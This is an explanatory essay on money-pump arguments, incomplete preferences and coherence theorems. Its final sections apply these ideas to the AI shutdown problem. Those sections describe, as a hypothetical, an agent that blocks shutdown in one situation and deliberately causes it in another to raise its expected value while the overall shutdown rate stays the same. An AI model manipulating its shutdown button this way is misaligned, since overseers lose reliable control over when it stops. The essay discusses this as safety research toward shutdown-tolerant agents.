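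Suppose the agent has 31 cents. An exploiter offers it the ticket on A for the 31 cents, and the agent accepts because it has no preference between them. The exploiter then offers 30 cents for the ticket, and the agent accepts again, so it has lost a cent. Defenders of completeness say this works against any gap in an agent's preferences, because the exploiter can choose the direction of each swap and an agent without a preference has no reason to object. Combined with Wald's theorem, which assumes complete and transitive preferences, such a money pump would help complete the argument for expected utility.

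Thornley replied in 2023 that the agent's preferences do not compel it to make either swap. It can refuse ever to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it gave up 31 cents for the ticket, it would then refuse to sell the ticket for 30 cents but would still be free to sell it for 32.

This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, plans by working backwards from later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. Under the policy, it takes Z. That would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y, and therefore, by transitivity, worse than X. But an agent that looked ahead would have taken X rather than leave itself only worse options.

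The assumptions matter because an agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money if its strict preferences are not transitive and it does not foresee later trades. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and Paris to London, but has a gap between Rome and London. It picks London over Rome, then pays a cent to upgrade to Paris and another to upgrade to Rome. It ends up with the holiday it could have chosen at the start, but two cents poorer. If it foresees the upgrades, it will realise that choosing London means going to Rome and losing two cents, so it will choose Rome at once. Without foresight, it must either lose the money or refuse an upgrade it wants.

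### What the theorems take for granted

Thornley concludes more broadly that no theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Wald's theorem comes closest, but it assumes the agent can already rank everything. The pricing theorem leaves a similar gap, because it does not require a price for any bet beyond those already traded.

Some critics say this defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any theorem that derives expected utility from reasonable-seeming properties of choice, and many theorems do that. On this view, forgetting to mention completeness is harmless. That would be true if everyone agreed that machines will have complete preferences, but completeness is a large part of what the argument about machines was meant to establish, so the argument cannot assume it.

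Another reply is that for any capable agent with gaps, there may be an equally capable agent without them that is easier to describe, and training might tend to produce the simpler one. That could well be true, but it would need evidence from training, and it is not a reason to think that an agent with gaps would lose money.

### Choosing a whole plan

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns Thornley's policy into a formal rule and separates two requirements. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose. The agent that swapped 31 cents for a ticket and then the ticket for 30 cents was unexploitable in this sense but not opportunistic.

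Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent discards every option that is worse than another, then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. Bradley allows intransitive preferences, but requires that a chain of preferences never return to its starting point if any step is strict. Petersen shows that such an agent cannot be exploited when outcomes are certain, even if it never looks ahead.

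To be opportunistic as well, the agent needs an extra rule, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly worse, at an earlier stage, than another currently acceptable plan. Petersen proves that this rule is enough for an agent that plans by backward induction, including under uncertainty. Strong Maximality alone is not enough, because backward induction compares options one choice at a time and can miss an earlier alternative.

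An agent with gaps may still have preferences that seem odd. Suppose it judges holidays by how restful and how interesting they are, with no fixed exchange rate between the two. A beach holiday scores 10 for rest and 0 for interest, a city holiday scores 0 and 10, and a country holiday scores 4 on both. A coin toss between the beach and the city averages 5 on each scale, so the agent prefers the toss to the country holiday. But whichever way the coin lands, the agent gets a holiday that it does not prefer to the country one.

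Preferences of this kind violate Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both this principle and independence. An agent with such preferences must therefore give up one of the two, but nobody can take its money just because it preferred the coin toss.

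### A profit between the two prices

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to remove them. In their example, two friends share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy first and the other ranks it last, so they never trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. If each gives up one veto, they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. They may have to use the vetoes at random, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall effect is then to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both friends want.

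The same argument applies to the election tickets. Suppose that each day there is a small chance that someone will offer to sell the agent a ticket on A for 25 cents, and an equal chance that someone will offer to buy one for 35. Both offers fall between the agent's prices, so it declines them. Consider a policy of accepting both kinds of offer. If p is the probability that A wins, the average profit from one purchase and one sale is

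(p − 0.25) + (0.35 − p) = 0.10 dollars.

This is ten cents whatever p is, so accepting is better than declining under every one of the agent's probabilities. That holds even though the agent does not know which offer will come next. To take the profit, it needs a policy for both kinds of offer before either arrives. An observer who saw it buy at 25 cents and sell at 35 might infer a single price of about 30.

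Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent must be maximising utility if no other strategy dominates its own. They also list gaps in their argument. The friends think about the future when they make the contract but not when they trade, and the values of the pizzas may change over time. If the friends disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no single contract that suits both, though they might be able to bet on their disagreement.

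Bales gives reasons to doubt that a machine would always go to this trouble. Companies face strong competition, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce preference cycles. Protection against exploitation is useful only if someone knows about the weakness and can use it, and the effort might be better spent on learning about the market. Bales also notes that a machine that builds a more consistent successor may dislike the result, since the successor will pay for things the original did not want. The same could happen when a machine fills a gap in its preferences. A successor that prefers A to B might pay a cent to get A, which the original would consider wasted.

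### Complete preferences from the outside

A version of the separation argument gives the most general form of Wentworth and Lorell's point. Suppose an agent judges plans by finitely many standards, such as the probabilities in its set, and can choose between plans at random. Each plan corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected values by each standard. Because the agent can randomise, these points form a convex set. If no plan is better than the chosen one by every standard, a hyperplane separates this set from the points that would be better. The hyperplane gives each standard a nonnegative weight, and the chosen plan maximises the weighted sum. The finite pricing theorem uses the same geometry, with outcomes in place of standards.

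Randomising is necessary here. Suppose a bet on a coin costs $1 and returns $3 if the agent calls it correctly. Neither calling heads nor calling tails is better than declining in both outcomes, because a wrong call loses $1. But declining is never the best choice, whatever probability the agent assigns to heads, because at least one call has an expected profit of 50 cents or more. If the agent can toss its own coin to decide what to call, its expected profit is 50 cents however the original coin lands, so declining is dominated.

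So an agent that avoids dominated plans can have gaps in its preferences and still behave, within any one plan, as though it had a utility function. In comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the agent in effect picks a complete ranking at the start and follows it from then on. Petersen replies that a choice does not reveal a ranking. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have chosen the water, and might do so if offered the same choice again.

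Petersen also proves results about options that the agent did not foresee. If new choices involve only outcomes that the agent already knew were available, its earlier choices never force it to favour one acceptable outcome over another. New outcomes can have that effect, but only to a limited extent. If outcomes fall into groups, and two outcomes are comparable exactly when they are in the same group, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are groups, however many decisions it has made.

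These results show that gaps can survive, but Wentworth's objection is about what an observer will see after the agent has chosen a plan. Bales mainly wants to predict behaviour, defines preferences as dispositions to choose, and suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. The election example supports this when offers are frequent and the agent can anticipate them. We may be able to predict much less from the agent's past behaviour when a new kind of offer appears, because the weights that fitted its old plan need not fit the next one.

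### Preferences that allow shutdown

Thornley is interested in preference gaps because of the shutdown problem. The theorems about the shutdown button assume complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences will leave the button alone only if it values a short life and a long one exactly equally, and any small improvement to either gives it a reason to interfere. If the agent has a gap between the two, a small improvement need not give it that reason. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they stay useful but do not resist being turned off.

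Under this proposal, an agent prefers one history to another only if both have the same length. It tries to do well whether it runs for an hour or a day, but does not prefer the day to the hour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for gaps in preferences, using a game in which a machine serves a person's preferences and may defer to the person, block a shutdown instruction or cause one. One of its conditions is that the machine's preferences about its task and about the shutdown instruction should not depend on each other.

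Wentworth's objection is that such an agent might still interfere with the button by trading one kind of situation against another. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and in each there is a 50% chance of shutdown unless the agent interferes:

| | Value if it keeps running | Value if someone shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| First situation | 10 | 2 |
| Second situation | 2 | 10 |

The agent never compares a number in one column with a number in the other. It can still care about when people shut it down, even if it does not care how often they do. If it leaves the button alone, the average value is 6 when it keeps running and 6 when it is shut down. If it blocks every shutdown in the first situation and causes one every time in the second, both averages rise to 10, while the overall chance of shutdown stays at 50%.

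Petersen answers that Thornley's proposal also sets conditions on how the agent chooses between gambles, which are meant to stop it from manipulating the button. The gaps are intended to make the agent indifferent to shifting probability between shutdown times. But Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all the conditions would behave, so the exchange did not settle whether it would want to make the trade in the table.

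Thorstad describes 2026 experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents in small grid-based games. The agents could lengthen a game by moving onto a button. The reward discouraged them from repeatedly choosing the same length, and the researchers scored them on how evenly they chose between the available lengths and how well they did given the length. The researchers concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. To exclude the trade in the table, an agent would need to keep the chances even within each situation, because an agent that kept them even only on average could still choose when to be turned off.
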